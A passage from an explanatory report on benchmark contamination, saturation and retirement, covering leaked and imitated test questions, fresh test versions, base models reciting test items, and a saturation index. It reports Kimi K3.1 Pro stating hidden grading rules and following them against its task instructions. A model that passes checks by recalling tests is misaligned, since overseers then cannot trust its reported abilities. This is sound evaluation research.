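| MBPP | None | 46.4 (whole test) | 46.4 (whole test) | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewritten versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training the model on half of MuSR raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on other text that resembled MuSR only in topic had almost no effect. If the owner of MuSR had kept the unseen half secret, scores on that half would have been just as inflated as scores on the public half.

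The results on MBPP were different. Training on exact copies helped mainly with the copied questions, as expected from memorisation. Training on rewritten versions helped both halves about equally, although the seven-point gain on the unseen half is within the margin of error. It also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

So training on imitations of test questions can raise only the score or also improve the model, depending on the test. The MuSR result is less clear than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored barely above random guessing on True Detective, and a test that is far too hard for a model may not show a real improvement. On a third benchmark, made of logic puzzles, training on rewritten versions barely helped and sometimes did harm.

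Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller amount, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with rewritten MuSR puzzles. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training. They call this amount realistic because it matches the rate at which they found near-equivalents of each MBPP question in Olmo 3's training data. But they found no near-equivalents of MuSR puzzles, and rates may vary a lot between benchmarks and developers.

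### Giving every model the same preparation

If developers prepare their models for a test to different degrees, one remedy is to prepare all the models equally before testing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares this to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, more than 2,300 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

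Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing and C is the computing power used for pretraining. Accuracy rises at a rate α once log C passes a threshold c. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones with equal computing power. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

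They then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also gave the extra training to only some of the older models, which then led the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the newer models' original lead. Giving all the older models the training removed that lead too.

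The format of the questions suggests that the original lead came from practice rather than leaked questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model rates most probable as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. In that format, the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. Removing the listed options from MMLU reduced the lead there to less than one point. The newer models were better at multiple-choice exams, but there was little evidence that they knew more.

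The case of GSM8K is less clear, because the practice may also have taught mathematics. If it did, the newer models really were better at it, and the experiment shows only that older models could have caught up with little extra training. After equal preparation, models trained with more computing power still did better, but the apparent improvement at a given level of computing power mostly disappeared. These models date from 2024 or earlier, before post-training became as important as it is now, so the effect could be much larger or smaller today.

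Equal preparation also makes different tests agree more about which models are better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first without extra training and then after training each model on the benchmark's practice set. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

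The extra training seems to have revealed an existing difference between the models, rather than simply making them more alike. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this. Before the extra training, they ranked the models by how well each one predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among models without post-training, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings made after the extra training (τ = 0.78).

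Rankings of models after equal preparation are most useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job. A buyer who won't train the model still needs to know how it performs as supplied.

### Why secrecy does not remove preparation

A private test protects against the kind of memorisation that Hasan and colleagues produced, but much less against preparation. Even if the owner of a new multiple-choice exam kept every question secret, a model would still have an advantage if it had more practice at multiple-choice exams or had practised on imitations written from the new exam's published design.

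Models are hard to prepare equally for a secret test, because someone has to supply practice questions that resemble the hidden ones, and many recent benchmarks come without any. Zhang and colleagues also note that some commercial providers don't easily allow outsiders to train their models, and their own study tested no models above 14 billion parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. This is easier and needs no access to the model's training. If a new model gains 20 points on the main benchmark and nothing on the related one, the gain probably comes from preparation.

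## Fresh and altered versions of public tests

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, but they can write new questions in the style of a public test, or change the old ones, and see whether the model does worse. A drop in score is hard to interpret because the original questions may have leaked into the training data, the new versions may be harder, or the difference may be due to chance.

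### New images for ImageNet

Researchers spent almost a decade choosing image classifiers by their scores on two public test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the progress was adaptive overfitting by making new test sets, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

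Every model scored lower on the new images, by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. If A is a model's score on a test and P is its accuracy over the whole population that the test represents, then

A(old) − A(new) = [A(old) − P(old)] + [P(old) − P(new)] + [P(new) − A(new)]

The first bracket is how much the old score overstates the model's accuracy, for example because developers tuned the model on that test. The second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new populations. The third is random error from sampling the new test, at most about one point with 10,000 images. So the drop had to come from tuning or from harder images.

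The results for one model can't separate these two causes, but the results for ten years of models can. If later models owed their high scores to tuning, they should have lost more on the new test than early ones. In fact they lost slightly less. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the best model's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the ImageNet models, the relationship was close to a straight line:

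new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. So small differences in how people chose the images could account for a drop of 11 points, even though the researchers had tried hard to avoid them. Few people who write fresh versions of a test can match the old one that carefully.

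The argument has a gap, because tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount would leave the same straight line. Randomly splitting one dataset and hiding half of it for several years would be a better check, but Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Kaggle's contests come close because they have a second, hidden test set, and Roelofs and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little overfitting there. This makes it more likely that harder images, rather than overfitting, explain the drop in ImageNet scores.

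### A fresh copy of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K, to measure the effects of contamination on language models. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and a target number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed.

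Three checks compared the difficulty of the new problems with that of GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Two old models, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is in principle the most useful, because those models cannot have seen either set, but models that old solve very few problems of this kind, so their scores had little room to fall.

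In the final version of the paper, the largest drop was 8 points. An earlier version gave 13, a figure that is still cited, for example in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the difference between its scores on the two tests has a margin of error of three to four points, so a small drop in a single model could easily be chance. But models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size and release, which is hard to explain by chance. The leading models of 2024, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

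Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops in score. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains some of the drop. The rest could come from training aimed at the benchmark.

A model that saw a public test in training doesn't always score lower on a fresh version. Mistral Large was the only model in its family that did equally well on both, and it would be odd if the developer had cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the model had become good enough to solve such problems whether or not it had seen them. The same could be true of the other leading models. A fresh copy of an easy test is therefore a poor way to find out whether the strongest models have seen the original.

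### Familiar coding tasks with small changes

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which applies the same idea to coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs to finish a software task. MaxxBench alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and grading tests to match.

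Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. They then repeated the comparison on two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Noise is unlikely to explain drops this large. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the set-up of the test machines alone can shift an agent's score by more than the few points that separate the leading models, but Qin and colleagues used the same set-up for the original and altered tasks. Each agent attempted every original task four times and every altered one twice. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on each drop would be about eight points. That figure is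 rough because attempts at the same task are not fully independent. The two models also dropped by similar amounts, which is further evidence against noise.

It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks are more difficult. An extra requirement gives a model another way to fail, and a 15-point drop is not much larger than the one Recht and colleagues traced to slightly harder photographs. GSM1k addressed this problem by testing human solvers and old models, and similar checks would make the MaxxBench result much more informative.

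An agent can also be brittle, coping badly with small departures from what is usual, even on a task it has never seen. For example, it may habitually name files a certain way because most programmers do. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for one kind of brittleness. It took 111 tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, another benchmark for agents, and started each agent from work that an earlier agent had submitted as complete but that still failed the tests. The new agent gets no hint about what is wrong. If it does worse than it would from a clean start, it may be bad at checking another agent's work, and the lower score would not show whether the original tasks had leaked.

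If an agent scores 84% on familiar tasks and 68% on slightly different ones, a buyer should not expect 84% in real use, and may not care whether the gap comes from leaked tasks or a brittle agent. The benchmark's owner does need to know, because replacing the tasks would solve the problem of leaked tasks but would not make the agent less brittle.

### Grading rules that the agent never received

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found more specific evidence in November 2026 by examining what Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote while it worked on Terminal-Bench. This benchmark gives an agent a command-line task and grades the result with tests that the agent cannot see during the task, which is a weaker restriction than keeping the tests private from developers. Qin and colleagues recount that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part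 of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

Qin and colleagues repeated the audit in two ways. First, they let each model solve 63 tasks normally and had an automatic judge look for hidden rules in what it wrote. The judge found hidden rules in 9 tasks for K3.1 Pro and in 1 for K3. Then they wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received. This produced hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and in 6 of 66 for K3.

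One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specified ranges for the voices. K3.1 Pro still listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is weaker than it looks, because music textbooks give such ranges and a good model might guess them. In another task, about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation but left it out, despite doubts about the physics, because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the answer was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

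The comparison with K3 helps separate guessing from recall. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two models share the same base and differ mainly in post-training, so K3 should know about as much music theory as its successor. K3's 6 tasks out of 66 roughly indicate how often a model guesses a rule or the judge makes a mistake. K3.1 Pro may be a better guesser, but guessing would not explain why it followed a rule that its instructions contradicted.

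The evidence therefore suggests that the model learned the rules during post-training, but it doesn't show how. The developer may have trained the model on text that included the tests. Or the model may have practised on the tasks by trial and error, with the hidden tests deciding the reward, and learned the rules without ever reading the tests. According to Maier, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for K3.1 Pro. Nobody knows how many of those successes depended on a recalled rule, because an agent that knows a rule might have passed without it.

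### Base models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues found the clearest evidence of leaks in base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. A base model can only continue text, so an evaluator typically shows it a few solved questions and then a new one. After answering, the model goes on to write another question in the same format. Evaluation software normally cuts off this extra text, but they let four public base models keep writing across 20 benchmarks and compared the extra questions with the rest of each benchmark's test set.

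They used a strict rule for counting a test question as leaked:

1. The model must write out the whole question, along with all its answer options or any passage that goes with it.
2. It must give the benchmark's own reference answer in the same place. For a programming problem, this means the exact reference program, and a different program that works does not count.
3. Only capital letters and spacing may differ. Paraphrases do not count.
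4. The question must not have appeared anywhere in the text that the evaluator supplied.

The table gives the percentage of questions that leaked under this rule for each of four of the benchmarks. OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions, and GPQA asks graduate-level ones. The last two rows give each model's average score over all 20 benchmarks, first as usual and then with every leaked question marked wrong.

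| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, leaked | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K, leaked | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA, leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GPQA, leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

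The rival explanations for a drop in score (harder questions, noise and brittleness) can't explain why a model would write out test questions that weren't in its prompt. Given one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE produced 15 more in the order of the test set, and 14 matched completely. Given a HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four, including a misspelling in the original ("examble") that it couldn't have worked out by reasoning.

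Qin and colleagues point out one exception, WinoGrande. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of it, including the two that were clean on almost every other test.

### How much of the score came from the leak

Marking the leaked questions wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. This shows how much the leak could matter, but it is a harsh way to estimate the model's ability, because ERNIE might have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. On GSM8K, for example, its score falls from 91% to 17%. The 17% comes entirely from the fifth of the questions that the probe did not detect as leaked. ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly, so it would not score as low as 17% on a clean version of the test.

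On GPQA the difference is larger. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and about 50% of the others. The other three models scored 48% to 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead came entirely from questions it could recite. The leaked questions may also have been easier, which the other three models' scores on them could help show.

ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks is about 84, still the highest of the four, if each benchmark is scored only on its undetected questions. That figure is probably too high, because a question can leak without the model reciting it. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same problems as HumanEval but has stricter grading and different reference programs. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the problems in HumanEval+, but only 6.1% with the exact reference program, so the strict detection rule left most of its score intact. The leak is certain, but it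 is unclear whether ERNIE would rank first or last without it.

The probe can miss leaks for the same reason, so a result of zero doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean. It also requires a base model that continues text freely, which developers of closed commercial models don't usually offer. Results from four open models, all from Chinese companies, are weak evidence of how common leaks are elsewhere. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) provides some evidence about closed models. It reports training leakage and flawed grading in a widely used coding benchmark, and its discussion of contamination covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

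It is also hard to tell whether leaks are becoming more common, as the title *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests. Two of the four base models had few leaks, and there are no results from the same probe on older models. Leaks did increase from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, but that before-and-after comparison covers only one developer's models.

### Why the findings from 2019 and 2026 differ

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies found little sign that heavy use had made public tests unreliable, while the 2026 studies found that some models had memorized the tests. These findings are compatible because they concern different ways for information about a test to reach a model. ImageNet classifiers learned from a separate set of training images, so the test could influence them mainly through the scores that researchers saw. Those scores reveal little about the test unless someone deliberately exploits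 them. A language model can be trained on the questions and answers themselves, and a few copies in its training data can be enough to inflate its score.

The difference also helps explain why the ImageNet ranking held and the base-model ranking may not have. The new ImageNet pictures were harder for all the models, so their scores dropped by similar amounts and their order stayed roughly the same. Leaks, however, affect models unevenly. ERNIE had been trained on most of OpenBookQA and the other three models apparently had not, so an old ranking can be wrong even when the benchmark still works well for most of the models on it.

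The 2019 results are therefore weak evidence that a public test is safe for language models. The 2026 results also do not show that adaptive overfitting has become worse, because none of these studies separates it from the effects of leaked or imitated questions.

### Tests that expire on a schedule

A fresh copy of a test can leak too. Zhang and colleagues planned for this by keeping GSM1k private and promising to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Commercial providers received the questions during testing, so the researchers also held back a few extra problems, which could later help reveal a leak.

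*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArxivRoll. Every six months, the team generates a new test from recent research papers, runs it privately on a range of models, and then publishes it marked as expired. Outsiders can then check the results, but nobody should reuse the questions. A program writes three kinds of question, in which the model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or choose the passage that comes next.

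Liang and colleagues also use the tests to measure how much public benchmarks overestimate a model. For a public score p and a private score q in the same field, the core of their measure is

2(p − q) / (p + q)

A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67, while equal scores give 0. But the two tests require different skills, solving school mathematics problems and putting sentences from a mathematics paper in order, and a model could be better at one than the other without any leak. Scores on two nearly identical sets of photographs can differ by 11 points, so a gap between such different tasks is poor evidence of cheating.

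Liang and colleagues checked that the random choices in their program made little difference. They generated one test 32 times from the same papers, and the scores of a small Llama 3 model varied with a standard deviation of less than one point. But the model's accuracy was only about 24% to 32%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Guessing would also produce stable scores, so the same result for a strong model would be more reassuring. The rankings agree moderately well with those of Chatbot Arena, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.76.

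ArxivRoll builds its private questions from papers that are already public, so a model trained on one of those papers may have memorized the sentence missing from a question. Renewing the test protects against this only if the papers are newer than the training data of every model in the comparison.

### What renewal costs

Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that frequently renewing a test makes it harder to track progress over time. If a model scores 60% on the spring test and its successor scores 65% on the autumn test, the successor may be better or the autumn test may be easier.

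Cognition's coding benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 47.5% and 26.3%. The new tasks require changes to 67% more files on average, and the grading is stricter, so the new version may simply separate strong agents from weaker ones more clearly. Gemini's larger drop should therefore not be read as a sign of overfitting.

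ArxivRoll offers a partial solution. Liang and colleagues can calculate their measure from models' accuracies or from their ranks. Using accuracies lets them add new models to a comparison, but only on the same tests, while using ranks lets them compare results from different periods, but only for the same set of models. Neither version lets them compare this year's models on this year's test with last year's models on last year's test, which is the comparison people following progress usually want.

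The usual way to compare scores across two editions of a test is to run some of the same models on both. Recht and colleagues' straight line for ImageNet in effect converts old scores to new ones, with 80% on the old test corresponding to about 69% on the new one. The conversion works only if any inflation in the old scores is the same for every model, so the owner of a renewed test should use models trained before either edition existed. Those models also have to remain available. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but companies withdraw commercial ones, as Facchini found.

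Al-Lawati and colleagues want to avoid renewal by publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it stores intermediate calculations that it uses to produce the answer. They would publish those calculations instead of the question's text. The method is still a proposal. Someone would have to translate the calculations into each model's internal format without changing the question's difficulty, and developers of closed models would have to let evaluators input them.

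The right interval between renewals depends on how quickly test material reaches new models, and six months may already be too long. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and K3.1 Pro followed in October. In those three months, the share of Terminal-Bench tasks on which the model listed hidden rules rose from 9% to 52%.

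## Comparisons across many benchmarks

Some researchers have compared many benchmarks to see how long they last. They mostly measure saturation, because a leaderboard shows whether the best models' scores have bunched together but not whether the questions leaked. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some now saturate faster. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

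*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed survey. The researchers started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major developers between 2022 and 2025, kept those with at least five appearances and usable leaderboards, and added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and the private ones were no less saturated than the public ones. Both results depend on how the researchers measured saturation.

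### The saturation index

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best models on a leaderboard. Let s₁ be the top score and s₅ the fifth, both as fractions, and let n be the number of questions. Then

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-place models, measured in standard errors. If the two models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As R grows, the index falls towards 0. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 counts as very high. Of the 29 benchmarks, 14 were in the very high group.

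The saturation index depends heavily on how its formula uses n, the number of questions. Unusually, the formula divides by √n where the ordinary formula for a standard error divides by n, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the top model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%. SE is then 6.6 points, R is 0.76 and the index is 0.56, or moderate saturation. With the full n, SE is 1.2 points, R is 4.3 and the index is about 0.00000001, or no saturation. If the formula ignored the size of the test, the index would be 0.98, or very high saturation.

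Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root as a compromise. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would have made the largest tests look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The error should arguably also be larger than the ordinary formula gives, because leaderboard scores vary with prompts and test machines. Extra questions don't remove that variation, but √n doesn't estimate it either.

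The table shows five examples from the study. The columns marked √n give the published figures, and the last two columns give the results of the same calculation with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R with √n | Index with √n | R with n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
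| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 4.2 | near 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 8.7 | near 0 |

The study adopts the usual standard that two models are distinguishable when R is at least 1.96. When R is calculated with √n, none of the five benchmarks meets this standard, including Humanity's Last Exam, which the study describes as still separating models well. With the full n, three meet it, including LiveCodeBench, which the study counts as highly saturated. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has stopped distinguishing models.

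The study's sensitivity analysis supports this. Switching from √n to n left the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level out of five. When test size was ignored, 23% stayed at the same level, and when the top three models were used instead of the top five, 48% did. Akhtar and colleagues note that most of the benchmarks that changed level moved to a neighbouring one. Even so, the figure of 29 of 60 is much less certain than the order of the benchmarks.

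The word "saturated" is also a problem because it implies that the best models are near the benchmark's ceiling. The study calls a benchmark stagnated instead if the best models are bunched well below the ceiling, because better models may spread out again. But the study estimates the ceiling as the best score so far, so the top model is always at the estimated ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has the highest index in the table, although its best models scored only about 79%.

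### Age and size

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The evidence for age is weaker than this suggests. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age predicted saturation better in a regression that accounted for other features, but one version of that regression had 20 terms for only 60 benchmarks, so it could fit well partly by chance.

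The study also compares old and new benchmarks at a single point in time instead of following each one from its release, so it can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts. The 43% is perhaps the more striking figure, because it means that scores on many benchmarks had bunched together within two years. The leaderboards date from around the end of 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

The result for test size is partly built into the index. If the top scores are 95% and 90%, the index is 0.83 for a test of 100 questions and 0.16 for a test of 10,000. A larger test distinguishes better between models with similar scores, which is a good reason to write more questions, but it isn't evidence that a larger test takes longer to wear out.

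Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, although Feldman and colleagues' theory predicts that free-form answers are harder to overfit. This result is compatible with the theory, because scores can bunch together without any overfitting.

### Why private benchmarks saturate too

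Akhtar and colleagues compared 52 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation. They conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone as a long-term defence against saturation. That advice is reasonable, but the data can't show that secrecy has no effect.

Eight private benchmarks are too few to reliably detect a benefit from secrecy. Suppose half of the public benchmarks were highly saturated. A standard test (Fisher's exact test) would find a significant difference only if none of the eight private ones were. If secrecy cut the rate from a half to a quarter, the chance of that would be 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so the test would miss this large benefit about nine times out of ten. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index itself, which uses more information than a yes-or-no classification but doesn't make up for having so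 few private benchmarks.

The label "private" may also cover different degrees of secrecy. The annotators recorded whether a benchmark and its correct answers were publicly accessible, so a test with public questions and hidden answers could have counted as private. Developers can still imitate the questions in such a test.

The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not solve, is that saturation differs from overfitting. If models really become better at mathematics, their scores will all approach 100% even on a mathematics test that has never leaked. Keeping a test private is supposed to make its scores more accurate, but accurate scores can be bunched together as closely as inflated ones.

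A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the top five models score between 80% and 82% on 1,000 questions, which gives an index of 0.96. The developer of the leading model then trains it on the test, and it scores 98%. The index falls to 0.003, so the benchmark appears to separate models very well, although its ranking is less reliable than before. Leaks often affect one model much more than others, as the base models that recited test questions show.

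To find out whether keeping tests private reduces overfitting, researchers would have to compare scores on public and private tests with scores on new questions of equal difficulty, which the saturation study wasn't designed to do.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

If a saturated benchmark is a valid measure of some task and all the best models score near 100% on it, Akhtar and colleagues say that the task can count as solved. But they found documented problems, such as wrong answers, leaks or ambiguous questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about models' abilities is settled. They add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, since officials often can't update them as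 fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and assess whether each one tested the ability it was meant to measure. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark creators defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical methods for comparing models. Without such methods, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck, even when the benchmark is new.

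The review recommends, among other things, that benchmark creators define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures it. For example, a reasoning test that marks correct answers wrong when they are in an unexpected format partly measures whether a model has learned the format.

A review of this kind checks how well creators justify their benchmarks, and a poorly justified benchmark may still be a good measure. But a claim is hard to revalidate if nobody wrote down its assumptions.

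### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that the field lacks guidance on when and how to stop using a benchmark. They propose criteria for retiring one fully or partially, and a procedure for doing so. They worry that people will keep citing scores after a benchmark has stopped serving its purpose, which can exaggerate or hide what models can do.

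Partial retirement is useful because benchmarks fail in different ways. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answers, the owner can remove them, but that won't fix a benchmark whose questions have leaked. A saturated benchmark can't rank the leading models but may still work for checking that a small, cheap model has basic skills.

Akhtar and colleagues want creators to decide, while designing a benchmark, how they will revise or retire it once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. This would stop owners from inventing reasons later to keep using a popular benchmark. But applying the rule mechanically could retire a benchmark too early, because scores bunched at 79% may separate again when a new kind of model arrives. The owner would first need to find out why the scores had bunched, which can take a lot of work.

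### The withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark from 2023 that draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Because many of the original tasks were unfair, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark also had a role in safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of one of the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

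By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
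- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If all of these were impossible for a model without inside knowledge, the benchmark's errors would limit honest scores to about 84%, and scores had plateaued only three points below that. The actual limit could be different because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

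The training leaks affected every leading model that OpenAI tested, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The leaks matter more because some of the tests are also flawed. When a test demands a function name that the description leaves out, a model that solves the problem still fails unless it remembers the original fix. Further gains on those tasks would therefore reflect memory more than skill.

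In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The benchmark had come out only 18 months earlier, after three experts had reviewed each task.

### The replacement fails as well

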